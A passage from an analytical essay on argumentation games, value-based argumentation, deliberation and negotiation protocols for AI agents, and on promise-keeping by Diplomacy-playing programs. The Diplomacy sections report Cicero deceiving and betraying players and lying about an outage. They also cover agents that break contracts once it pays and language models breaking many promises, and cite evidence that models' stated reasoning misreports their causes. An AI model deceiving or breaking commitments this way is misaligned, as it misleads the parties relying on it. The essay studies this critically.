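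Instead of conceding, South could have produced a statement from the resident that she had shut the windows (argument *D*). *D* and the log attack each other, so every argument now has an attacker, F(∅) is empty, and no argument is accepted. Dung shows the same effect with Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and presumably not one because he was a Republican. Dung also defines a more permissive rule, under which a reasoner can accept any largest possible set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together counter every attack on them. Here the reasoner could accept either {*A*, *C*} or {*B*, *D*}.

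An empty result means that North hasn't shown the runs to be quiet, but it doesn't favour South. South would also have failed if it had opened by claiming that they were too loud. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which firm has to prove its case, and the two may need to settle that beforehand. Breaking the tie requires a way to rank arguments, for instance by the values they promote.

### Stalling

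South could also have kept asking why it should believe the log, and then why it should believe the technician who vouches for the log. Prakken notes that a player can often keep challenging endlessly unless the reasons have to come from a fixed stock of information, and that a player can avoid defeat by never giving in.

Prakken's own game deals with part of this by tracking who is ahead after every move. A move is "in" if every attack on it has been successfully answered, and "out" otherwise. The proponent is ahead whenever the opening claim is in. North was behind after move 2 because it hadn't yet answered a challenge, took the lead at move 3, lost it at move 5 and regained it at move 6. In a stricter version, players can only make moves that could change who is ahead, and the turn passes as soon as the lead changes. South could still challenge the log under this rule, but it couldn't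 pad the record with side issues.

Prakken mentioned two remedies for the remaining cases. The players can agree in advance on facts that neither may dispute, or a referee can reverse the burden of proof, so that South would have to give a reason for doubting the log. He expected the problem to be worse with software than with people. He warned that self-interested programs "will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing", so designers may have to write down conventions that people follow without being told.

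### The PERSUASIO debates

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes PERSUASIO, a platform that runs the 2006 game on ordinary sentences. A language model labels each sentence as one of the six moves and then updates the speaker's commitment store. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model argued alone, as a team of components, and as a team that could also retrieve examples from a database of political arguments. In each team, one component listed the permitted replies, others drafted sentences for each reply, and another picked the most persuasive sentence.

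The 22 debaters took part in 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students. Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. A debater won if the opponent conceded the debater's opening claim or retracted their own. Debates without a winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a student was involved, counted as draws.

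Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters in two ways. What they call the logical ranking was based on wins and losses. For the subjective ranking, 3,234 crowdworkers made 9,702 pairwise comparisons of debate excerpts, each time choosing the speaker who had presented the more persuasive arguments. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ such that *i* beats *j* with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

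Readers put the nine model set-ups in the top nine places. A student whom readers had placed 15th came first in the logical ranking. The table gives each set-up's place out of 22, with the readers' ranking before the arrow and the logical ranking after it.

| Model | Alone | Team | Team with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 → 4 | 5 → 11 | 1 → 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 → 12 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 → 2 | 7 → 8 | 6 → 5 |

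The two set-ups that readers liked best ranked 13th and 14th on results. The two rankings differed on the order of about 38 per cent of all pairs, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. Robinson and colleagues conclude that sounding persuasive does not always mean arguing well.

The gap is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Five students made the logical top ten (six according to the paper's text, but its table lists five). The models still did better overall, with an average logical place of 8.0 compared with 13.9 for the students. Working as a team didn't reliably help. Grok 3 rose from 12th to 3rd on results, but GPT-4o fell from 4th to 11th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 8th. Many of the scores were close, the paper reports no significance tests, and Mistral Medium never debated a student when working alone.

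The word "logical" is also too strong for what the study measured. In PERSUASIO, a model lost when it judged that it had itself made a losing concession or retraction. The study didn't compute which arguments survived in Dung's sense. The prompts ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, so a model could rank high because it argued well or because it rarely conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in their willingness to concede, and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral judge.

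The study doesn't settle whether the models obeyed the rules and stood by their own commitments, because it gives no count of illegal moves or contradictions. The platform put the rules in the models' prompts, and the teams had a component that worked out which replies were permitted. The prompts also asked the models to stay coherent with earlier commitments, but the updating steps Robinson and colleagues describe look only for repeated, conceded and retracted statements. Prakken had proposed an optional rule that every move must leave the speaker's commitments consistent, but enforcing it would have required a platform to detect contradictions in free text.

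The three models had difficulty labelling the moves, scoring between 0.60 and 0.62 on a test of 60 sentences. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the six moves, on which 1 is perfect. The models mostly confused "why" with "question". A "why" calls for reasons and a "question" only asks for an opinion, so this mistake could let a debater seem to have answered a challenge without giving any reason. When agents argue in prose, the commitment store therefore depends partly on how another model interprets what they say. Two firms could avoid this by making their agents label their own moves, and dispute the labels only when it mattered.

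These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may label moves and track commitments much better. The teams had different roles and a common goal, but each team produced the lines of a single debater. None represented a firm or had anything to lose by conceding, so the results are weak evidence of how whole AI organisations would argue with each other.

### Do the rules make persuasion rational?

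If both firms' agents follow the rules perfectly, South can examine, challenge and reject every reason North gives, which is most of what rational persuasion requires. The rules also make evasion visible. If North never answers the "why" at move 2, anyone reading the record can see that the challenge is still open and the claim has no support.

But a forged log is as effective in this argument as a genuine one, because Dung's method considers only the attacks between arguments. No rules of debate can make premises true, though these rules at least isolate the premise that needs checking. By move 6 the dispute is only about whether the log is accurate, and North has publicly committed itself to the log's contents. The firms could also agree beforehand to treat readings from a council-owned meter as fact. This helps as long as someone other than North can inspect the log or the meter. If the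 only evidence comes from North's software, South can't check the premise, even though it knows which one to check.

Selective evidence is harder to catch. North may have measured the noise on twelve nights and cited only the quietest. Every statement it made would be true, and no rule obliges it to mention the other eleven. Prakken proved that the current winner matches the verdict of the underlying logic under certain conditions. One condition is that the players have made every relevant counterargument that the statements so far allow. The proof concerns the information the players put forward, so it doesn't cover readings that North withheld.

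However, an opponent has a motive to look for the omitted readings, which is the usual defence of adversarial debate. South can use the "question" move to ask whether other readings exist. North then has to say yes, lie on the record, or decline to take a position, which would look suspicious. This works when South wants fewer night runs, but not when both sides gain from the omission. If the two firms have already settled on 10 night runs, neither has any reason to ask about the loud nights, and their debate could follow every rule without the readings ever coming up.

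The reason South's agent gave for conceding may not be why it conceded. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) summarises evidence that a language model's stated reasoning can misreport what led to its answer. Models sometimes give the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning. When models trained to reason step by step used a hint in a question, their stated reasoning mentioned it only in a minority of cases. South's agent might therefore cite the log when it actually conceded because of the conversation's length. Some agents also change their choice without saying so.

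Chang and Chang still propose that no agent should store a memory or clear a plan for action until the system has recorded the claim, the evidence, the tests and the verdict in a fixed format. They argue that the record makes the consequences of the model's reasoning attributable and open to challenge, without claiming that it makes the model more correct. Their paper presents a design without experiments, but the point is reasonable. We accept something similar from judges, whose written reasons bind later cases regardless of what they were thinking at the time. If South accepts the log in March, North can hold South to the same standard of evidence in April.

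This addresses the worry about accountability better than the worry about manipulation, which depends on what made South concede. South's owners could investigate this by running their agent again without the log. If it still concedes, the log probably wasn't the cause.

### Promises and residents

The first of the four tests is whether parties give reasons and answer each other's. These games do much better on it than the early agent languages because answering is part of the rules. On the second test, they identify the claims that need checking but don't give anyone access to the evidence.

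These games hardly address the third test, whether promises bind. Commitments in them are to statements, so North may concede that 10 night runs would be best for everyone and then run 30 without contradicting anything in its store. It may also retract the statement whenever the rules allow, which is reasonable for an opinion but would undermine a promise. Promises therefore need a separate kind of record. In *GenCoord* (2026), a study of language-model agents that divide up tasks, the agents talk freely but use explicit markers to make deals. One marker encloses the list of tasks each agent would take on, and another accepts that particular proposal, so saying "good idea" does not count as acceptance.

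In principle, outsiders fare a little better than they did under FIPA. Prakken's specification allows third parties but assumes that they are neutral, like a judge. The residents are not neutral about lorries at night, so they would have to join as opponents of North's claim. Under the rules of pure persuasion, a proponent wins only when every opponent has accepted the claim, so North would have to convince both South and the residents. This would give the residents a veto, but only over the claim that 30 night runs are quiet enough, and the firms could concede that the runs are loud and still agree on them.

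## Arguing over values and shared plans

If North concedes that 30 night runs are loud and still wants them, more evidence about noise won't change its mind. The two firms then agree on the facts but disagree about how much sleep matters compared with profit. Bench-Capon discusses this kind of dispute in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, using the example of two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects that society should reward enterprise. Neither is likely to back down, but each can accept that the other has a good argument. The first can agree that enterprise deserves a reward, just not at the expense of equality.

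### Attacks that depend on the audience

Dung's method records only which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon adds values to it. His framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, valpref⟩. AR is the set of arguments, "attacks" is the attack relation, and V is a set of values. Val gives the value that each argument promotes or defends, and valpref is the audience's ranking of the values. The audience is whoever has to be convinced, so two firms with different rankings are two audiences.

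An attack no longer succeeds automatically. Argument *A* defeats argument *B* only if *A* attacks *B* and the audience does not rank *B*'s value above *A*'s:

defeats(*A*, *B*) ⇔ attacks(*A*, *B*) ∧ ¬valpref(val(*B*), val(*A*))

An attack therefore always succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience hasn't ranked the two values.

Let *N* be "allow 30 night runs", which promotes profit, and let *R* be "residents lose sleep", which defends health. *R* attacks *N*, and nothing attacks *R*.

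| Audience | Does *R* defeat *N*? | Arguments the audience accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Health first | Yes | *R* |
| Profit first | No, because *N*'s value ranks higher | *R* and *N* |

Both audiences accept *R*. Bench-Capon calls an argument like this objectively acceptable, because every ranking of the values leads to it. *N* is only subjectively acceptable, because only some rankings lead to it. Agreeing on *R* doesn't protect the residents' sleep, since two firms that put profit first could record the residents' loss, fully accept it and still send the lorries out.

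A ranking of values also doesn't show how much of each value is gained or lost. The residents lose 4 from ten night runs and 15 from 30, but an audience that ranks health first rejects both schedules, and one that ranks profit first accepts both. Neither ranking allows the ordinary view that a loss of 4 is worth it and a loss of 15 isn't. Somebody also has to decide which value an argument promotes. If North argues that its night runs improve road safety by keeping lorries away from the school run, an audience that ranks safety first will discount the residents' objection.

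### Arguments that work under either ranking

South can argue from profit, without making North care about sleep. Suppose the council would fine the firms more for 30 night runs than the runs would earn, and South points this out. That argument promotes profit, as *N* does, so its attack on *N* succeeds for every audience. If North puts profit first, it has to give up the 30 runs for its own reasons.

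In Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and is out, and uses some of hers. Hal's defence is that he may use other people's property to save his life. One reply, based on property, is that he must replace what he took, and another, based on life, is that he has put Carla's life at risk. Hal can plead that he is too poor to pay and that nobody should die of poverty, but the reply is that nobody may save himself by endangering someone else. Bench-Capon works through all six arguments and finds that an audience that puts life first and one that puts property first agree that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it.

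The audiences stop agreeing if Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself. The argument that Hal endangered her no longer applies, so the verdict again depends on whether an audience ranks life or property first. An audience that puts life first now excuses Hal even if he can't pay, while one that puts property first doesn't.

A dispute that looks like a clash of values may depend on a fact nobody has checked. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values, so they can defeat any argument, however the values are ranked. North can't dismiss a meter reading by saying it cares more about profit. Agents should probably look for such facts before concluding that their values conflict.

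Bench-Capon also gives rules for choosing which argument to add when a party dislikes the current verdict. An agent could use these rules to find common ground with a partner. It could equally use them to look for any argument that would overturn the verdict, because the rules depend on an argument's position in the dispute and not on whether the speaker believes it.

### A deliberation in eight stages

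Ranking values helps the firms judge proposals, but someone has to think of the proposals first. In *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) present what they describe as the first formal framework for jointly agreeing on a course of action. They had already set out its eight stages in an earlier version, *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001). North and South might go through the stages like this.

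| Stage | What the participants do | The depot talks |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a governing question | "How should we run the depot at night?" |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, facts and the criteria for judging proposals | North suggests earnings as a criterion, and South suggests the residents' sleep |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions | North suggests 30 night runs, and South suggests none |
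| Consider | Assess the proposals by the criteria | South states that 30 runs would cost the residents 15. North states that it would earn 14 less with none than with 30 |
| Revise | Change the proposals, goals or criteria in response | North suggests 10 runs |
| Recommend | Put one option to the group | North moves that they adopt 10 runs, and South accepts |
| Confirm | Accept the option a second time | Both firms repeat their acceptance |
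| Close | Withdraw from the dialogue | Both firms leave |

The stages follow a fairly loose order. Participants must discuss the question before they make proposals, and must have a proposal before they assess or recommend one. Otherwise, they can return at any time to any earlier stage except the opening.

The revise stage comes from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who thought a good objection should change a proposal as well as count against it. If someone objects that greedy relatives could abuse a law allowing euthanasia, the law's supporters can add a requirement that the patient be of sound mind and consent in advance. At this stage the firms can use objections to revise a proposal together, which persuasion dialogues don't provide for because one side has to win.

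The rules also let a participant say that it prefers 10 runs to 30 only after someone has assessed both options against a goal, constraint or criterion. If another participant asks it to justify an assertion, it must either retract the assertion or defend it in a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation. An option goes forward only if every participant explicitly accepts it.

Participants can still propose ideas freely, because a proposal, unlike an assertion, adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store. Many designers require an agent to put forward only what it can support by itself. Hitchcock and colleagues wanted to allow more than this because the best plan for a group may depend on information that no single member has in full. North knows its routes and South knows its loading bays, so neither may be able to show alone that a particular timetable works.

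Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, object that new facts can enter the commitment stores only at the inform stage. They describe a man who follows the instructions for fixing his printer and finds that it still doesn't work. If a program acting for him couldn't record the failure, it would keep recommending the same instructions. They propose an extra move, `disclose`, for adding facts at any time. The objection is weaker against the 2001 rules, which let participants return to the inform stage. It is stronger once a plan is in use, because the dialogue must close after confirmation. If the lorries are louder than expected in the first week, the firms have to open a new deliberation, and North doesn't have to join.

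Walton and colleagues also complain that researchers usually prove formal properties of such systems and give examples, but rarely measure whether the systems help. The 2001 paper fits that description, illustrating its rules with a short invented discussion about the health risks of mobile phones, which ends before anyone makes a recommendation.

Rival firms face a more basic difficulty. Hitchcock and colleagues assume that participants will share their information and preferences, but North and South each have a motive to withhold both because they earn different amounts under each schedule.

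### Offers that come with reasons

Argumentation-based negotiation is meant for parties in this position. In most automated bargaining, agents exchange only offers, and their preferences stay fixed. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) surveys systems in which agents can also send arguments, defined as information that may let an agent justify its own position or influence the other side's.

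Sometimes giving a reason only saves time. A union turns down an employer's pension offer, and the employer responds with a different pension. If the union had explained that its members wanted shorter hours, the employer could have offered those instead. Reasons can also change what a party wants. Rahwan and colleagues mention a buyer who prefers one make of car because he wrongly believes that it is safer. He may lose that preference if someone corrects his belief.

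This could happen at the depot. South expects to earn 50 with no night runs and 49 with 10. Suppose the second figure is lower because South thinks night lorries would still be in its loading bays at six in the morning. North sends trial records showing that the lorries leave by five. South checks them against its own logs, raises its estimate for 10 runs from 49 to 51, and now prefers 10 runs to none. North has improved its own position without paying South anything. This is rational persuasion, even though it happened during a negotiation.

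The same literature counts threats and promised rewards as arguments. A manager with a tight deadline can offer her staff a pay rise or threaten to sack them. Sarit Kraus, Katia Sycara and Amir Evenchik built an influential framework of this kind in 1998. As Rahwan and colleagues describe it, promises and threats can have exactly the same form:

Request(*j*, *i*, Do(*i*, α), Do(*i*, α) → Do(*j*, β))

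Agent *j* asks agent *i* to do α and adds that if *i* does α, *j* will do β. This is a promise if *i* wants β and a threat if *i* doesn't. A threat may lead *i* to decide against α. A program can't distinguish the two from the message alone, so it needs information about what *i* wants. Later frameworks added separate moves for threatening and promising.

Threats aren't rational persuasion in the sense used here. Suppose North threatens to poach some of South's customers unless South accepts 30 night runs. South has a reason to accept, and it can investigate whether North is able to poach them. But that reason has no bearing on whether 30 runs is a good schedule, and South would no longer have it if North changed its mind. A warning that the council will fine both firms is different because the fine doesn't depend on what North wants. A threat that North means to carry out is closer to coercion,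 and a bluff is manipulation.

Rewards also come from the speaker, but the other side can refuse them without losing anything. If the customers are worth 5 a week, North's threat cuts South's no-agreement outcome from 40 to 35, while an offer of money leaves it at 40. Rewards are therefore a normal part of bargaining, though they can harm outsiders. Together, the firms earn 96 with no night runs, 101 with 10 and 106 with 30. With 30 runs, North could pay South 8 a week, leaving North with 52 and South with 54. South would earn more than under any schedule without payments, and North would earn as much as it does with 10 runs, but the residents would lose 15.

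Some frameworks in the survey go further and require an agent to accept any request it can't argue against. This rule would suit colleagues sharing out tools. But if rival firms used it, the worse arguer would lose money to the better one, so a sensible owner wouldn't let an agent negotiate on those terms.

### When neither side has made a mistake

Suppose both firms go through every stage honestly, accept the same facts, correct their errors and understand each other's reasons. North still puts profit first, while South still puts health first. Neither has contradicted itself, so they have nothing left to refute and have only clarified what they disagree about. Hitchcock and colleagues noticed that people often disagree strongly about how much each criterion matters, and left the problem for later work.

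Some philosophers would reply that a firm *is* making a mistake if it ranks its profits above other people's health. They may be right, but they can't prove it with Bench-Capon's method, which accepts any consistent ranking.

Parties can also disagree when none of them is selfish. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies parties that use different principles to choose among outcomes that would benefit them all. In one of its games, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose *B*, 2 each if both choose *S*, and nothing if their choices differ. A player who wants the largest total prefers *B*, which gives a total of 5 rather than 4. A player who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible prefers *S*, which gives that player 2 rather than 1. Both principles are impartial, meaning that they would give the same answer if the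 players swapped places. But if the players hold different principles and neither gives way, both get nothing.

The same two principles can be applied to the depot by comparing each schedule with what would happen without an agreement. The answer also depends on whose gains and losses count.

| Principle | Counting the firms only | Counting the residents too |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 30 night runs | 10 night runs |
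| Best result for whoever does worst | 10 night runs | 0 night runs |

Leaving out the residents changes the schedule under either principle. Two agents could therefore agree on what fairness means and still choose different schedules because they disagree about who is affected.

Stastny and colleagues tested how well separately trained agents cooperate. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, the agents typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable outcomes, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same impartial principle and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one game, an agent treated some of its partner's moves as cheating and punished them, even though the partner was following a different impartial principle.

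The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of just one. Before punishing its partner, an agent checked whether the partner was following a different principle, and if so it picked again from its own set. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited. If North accepts either principle and South accepts only one, they will end up following South's.

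These were small learning programs that exchanged no reasons, so the results don't show whether talking would have helped. The programs also knew each other's payoffs, which rival firms usually wouldn't. But companies that train or instruct their agents separately would start from the same position as these programs, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they would settle on the same principle by chance.

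### Bargain, vote or ask people

The firms could bargain over the values themselves. South might accept 10 night runs if North pays for soundproofing in the nearest houses. Neither firm has to change its mind about what matters. But bargaining rewards exaggeration, since South gets more soundproofing if it claims to hold sleep sacred. The firms would also be trading something that belongs to the residents.

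Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could instead deliberate about which principle to use. For example, the firms might agree that the unit in which a party measures its gains shouldn't affect the outcome. This requirement rules out both principles in the table, because they compare one party's gains directly with another's, but it allows others, including the Nash bargaining solution. Agents may find it easier to agree on such a requirement before they have worked out which schedule it favours. Once they have, they can resume their old dispute by arguing over the requirement.

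Voting doesn't settle much between two firms that disagree. With more voters there are two things they could vote on. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) uses the term "defeat graph" for the attacks that succeed under one audience's ranking, so a group could vote on the ranking or on each attack separately. Voting on the ranking can go in a circle. Suppose three firms rank their values as follows:

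- Firm 1: health, profit, punctuality
- Firm 2: profit, punctuality, health
- Firm 3: punctuality, health, profit

Two of the three put health above profit, two put profit above punctuality, and two put punctuality above health, so majority voting doesn't produce the consistent ranking that Bench-Capon's method requires. The people who have to live with the result may also be outvoted or have no vote.

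The third option is to refer the question to people. This seems the best of the three for serious conflicts, because an agent that acts for a firm rarely has the authority to decide what the firm should value. The earlier argument still helps, because it leaves the owners with a short question and an agreed set of facts. The council or the residents would need a say too. People are too slow to review every deal when agents make hundreds a day, but they could set limits in advance. A rule that no schedule may cost the neighbours more than 5 a week would exclude 30 night runs and leave the agents to choose between 0 and 10.

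### Checks, promises and the residents

A party can lie about its values as well as about facts. North might falsely claim to put health first to look like a good partner. South can't inspect North's values, but it can compare that claim with what North supports. If North accepts that residents lose sleep and still argues for 30 runs, its position contradicts its claim to put health first. A forged log would work as well here as it did in the persuasion dialogue, because the eight-stage model includes that dialogue and relies on it for facts.

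The deliberation model handles promises somewhat better than the persuasion games. Its commitment stores label each entry by type, such as fact, goal or action, so the firms can tell the plan they adopted from the opinions they expressed. Because both firms accept the plan a second time at the confirm stage, neither can easily claim that it was only thinking aloud. But the rules do not penalise a firm that confirms 10 runs and then sends out 30 lorries.

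The record matters even more if the agents run on language models. Bădică and colleagues point out that a new fact given to such a model lasts only for the current session, unless developers retrain the model or store the fact outside it. South's agent could confirm a schedule on Monday and have lost it by Tuesday. The PERSUASIO debates did not test value rankings or the eight stages, and no experiment described in this section involved whole AI organisations.

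The residents' interests can enter the negotiation in more ways than under the earlier systems. Either firm can propose the residents' sleep as a criterion, which only gets their loss discussed, or the council's limit as a constraint, which can rule a schedule out. The residents could also join the deliberation themselves, perhaps through an agent of their own. Because every participant must accept the final plan, they could then block a schedule with 30 night runs. They could also block the schedule with no night runs, even though it would not harm them, and demand payment for letting it through. But Rahwan and colleagues knew of no argumentation-based negotiation framework with external rules on who may take part, so the firms could start without the residents.

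## Promises in the game of Diplomacy

A promise that no court enforces can still hold if breaking it would hurt the promiser later. Researchers have studied when this happens in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European country. A player wins by capturing 18 of the map's 34 supply centres (*Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 paper on detecting deception in the game). Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and players make little progress without such help. They therefore constantly promise each other support, but the rules don't require them to give it.

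Earlier game-playing programs mostly mastered contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and talking is useless. A program can become very strong at those games by playing against itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a program trained this way did badly at Diplomacy with several people, even without conversation, because it had learned habits that human allies didn't expect.

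### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero at Meta in 2022. It combined a planning component, which chose moves, with a small language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. The planning component gave the language model an "intent", a set of moves planned for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with that player's support, the language model might write a message asking for it.

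The planner had to predict what the other players would do. It assumed that each player *i* wants to do well but also behaves much as people usually do, and so chooses a strategy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected result when the others play π₋ᵢ. The strategy τᵢ is what people would probably do after the same conversation, D_KL measures how far πᵢ departs from it, and λ sets how much the departure counts. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) shows why imitating people would not have been enough, with the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In the training games, players sent such messages only after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitated those players might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing.

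Several filters then checked each message. One set caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65 per cent of messages that didn't fit the intent. A third blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Even if Cicero sent only honest messages, it could therefore still conceal a planned attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against people who didn't know that an AI was in their game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once.

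These scores are weak evidence that Cicero was persuasive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games with people and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was poor at deception and persuasion. Jonathan May, a member of that team, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero didn't react much to what other players told it. The article also reports that people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI.

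### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England there if anyone attacked. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany the two of them were ready to attack.

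According to the LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero*, Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's designers, had already defended it by saying that its messages matched the moves it was planning when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed its mind. Cicero did recompute its intent every time it sent or received a message. Park and colleagues reply that to make an honest commitment, a speaker must mean it at the time and then keep it. They also argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise. The LessWrong essay grants that Cicero's intent could technically have changed between every pair of messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because an intention that lasts a few seconds is hardly an intention.

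The messages can't settle what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, though a log of its intents might. The design does show how little a promise weighed afterwards. When Cicero chose its final move *a*, it maximised

uᵢ(*a*) + λ log τᵢ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

The second term rewards moves that people would make after the same conversation, which normally include keeping a promise. Suppose the conversation makes a betrayal 100 times less likely than the promised move. The betrayal then scores only 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, lower on this term. If an outright win counts as 1, Cicero would break its promise for an improvement of less than 1.5 percentage points. Promises about later turns were even less binding, because the planner chose intents only for the current turn and a model that imitated people filled in the rest. An offer of a lasting alliance therefore described what a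 human might do next year rather than anything Cicero had planned.

Park and colleagues are therefore right that Cicero's honesty didn't extend to keeping promises. However, they don't report how often such cases occurred, so Cicero could still have been "largely honest" across the 5,277 messages it sent. In one of their cases, Cicero told a player after a ten-minute outage that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Matching messages to intents couldn't have prevented that lie, because intents covered only moves on the board.

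### Agents that punish broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied promises between agents that did not use natural language. The agents, built at DeepMind, could only offer each other contracts for the coming turn. A contract is a pair (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the set of moves that agent *i* may still make and Rⱼ is the same for agent *j*. An agent breaches the contract if it makes a move outside its set. If North and South used this format, North's set might contain every schedule with at most 10 night runs.

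One protocol allowed two agents to agree only to leave each other's territory alone. The other allowed each agent to propose a contract with exact moves for both sides, and a contract took effect if both agents chose it. The agents simulated the next turn under possible contracts and looked for deals that balanced the two sides' gains compared with having no agreement. The researchers varied how many of the seven players were each type of agent, and ran 10,000 games for most comparisons.

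| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Makes contracts and always keeps them | Wins up to 2.49 times as often as agents that can't negotiate |
| Conditional Deviator | Makes contracts, then plays its best move on the assumption that its partner will keep them | Wins two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps contracts, and ignores a partner that breaks one for the rest of the game | Beats the deviators or greatly reduces their advantage |
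| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps contracts, and tries to make a partner that breaks one lose | Wins much more often than deviators when most players are Sanctioning Agents |

The 2.49 figure is for contracts that specify exact moves. Agents that could only agree on peace won at most 56 per cent more often than agents that couldn't negotiate.

A Sanctioning Agent punishes a broken contract by changing its own goal. After agent *j* breaks a contract, the Sanctioning Agent maximises Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning and Vⱼ is agent *j*'s. The researchers set α to 1, so the Sanctioning Agent would accept a drop of one percentage point in its chance of winning if this lowered agent *j*'s chance by more than one point.

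The deviators in the table broke contracts for even a slight advantage, which soon provoked retaliation. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator that kept its contracts until the gain from breaking them was high enough and the other players were weak enough. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version honoured 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of its exact-move contracts, but still won more often than the Sanctioning Agents, by 1.7 and 1.0 per cent respectively.

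The agent kept its promises 99.8 per cent of the time, but it waited to break them until its rivals were weak. Under the peace protocol, its first breach came on average at turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke a contract, though it would have won some of those anyway because its rivals were already weak. A firm choosing a partner should still care less about the overall rate than about whether the partner kept its promises when breaking them was worth a lot.

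Punishment also harms the punisher. When many agents break contracts, a Sanctioning Agent spends much of its effort hurting others and may do better if it stops. It may also gain by breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues examined both incentives and found that a population of punishers was nearly, but not fully, stable, so cooperation could slowly decline if the agents kept learning. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, reputation systems or something like courts might prevent this.

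The experiment made punishment easy in some ways. Every agent saw every move, so it knew at once whether a partner had broken a contract, and the designers had built in retaliation. North would need a gate counter, and owners willing to lose money to punish South.

### Language models as players

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. They followed four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2 per cent) and Kimi K2 the largest (51.2 per cent). The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

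| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues think the models understand what they would give up by keeping each promise, and break the ones that would restrict their moves. Mistakes in writing orders probably explain part of the pattern too. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a correct order. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, support orders were often invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a breach. The judging was also rough. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84 per cent of the time, but all three were GPT-4o and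 could have made the same mistakes.

A Sanctioning Agent would treat a botched order as a betrayal and punish the player responsible for the rest of the game. Among players that break a third to a half of their promises, such agents would soon be fighting nearly everyone. Newer models probably make fewer illegal moves, but that alone wouldn't make them more willing to keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage.

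### What promises need from a language

Punishment, reputation and binding contracts all depend on knowing who promised what and whether they did it, but they make different demands.

| Support for promises | Identity | Record | Test for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
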